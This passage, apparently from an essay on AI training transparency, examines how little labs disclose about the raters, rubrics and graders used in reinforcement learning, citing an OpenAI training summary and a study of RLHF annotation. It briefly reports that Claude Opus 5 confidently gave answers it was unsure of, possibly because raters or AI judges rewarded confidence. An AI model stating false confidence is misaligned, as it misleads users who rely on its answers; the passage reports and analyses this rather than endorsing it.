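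OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure for European regulators, mentions "experienced professionals" who helped to create data representing real-world knowledge work. It doesn't give their number or hours, or say whether they wrote examples, drew up rubrics or graded the model's output. For the earlier GPT-5.6, OpenAI refers to information that "human trainers and researchers provide or generate". Its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra attributes the model's better alignment partly to changes in grading during reinforcement learning, and an outsider would especially want to know who or what read the text being graded.

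*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* found that technical reports often leave choices about raters, instructions and validation partly or wholly unexplained.

The missing details would help explain faults in current models. Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of, even though the model is more accurate overall than its predecessor. The cause could have been raters who reward confidence when they can't check the facts, an AI judge with the same weakness, or some other part of training. Anthropic could narrow this down by comparing human and AI verdicts on confident wrong answers, but nobody outside the company has the data to do so.
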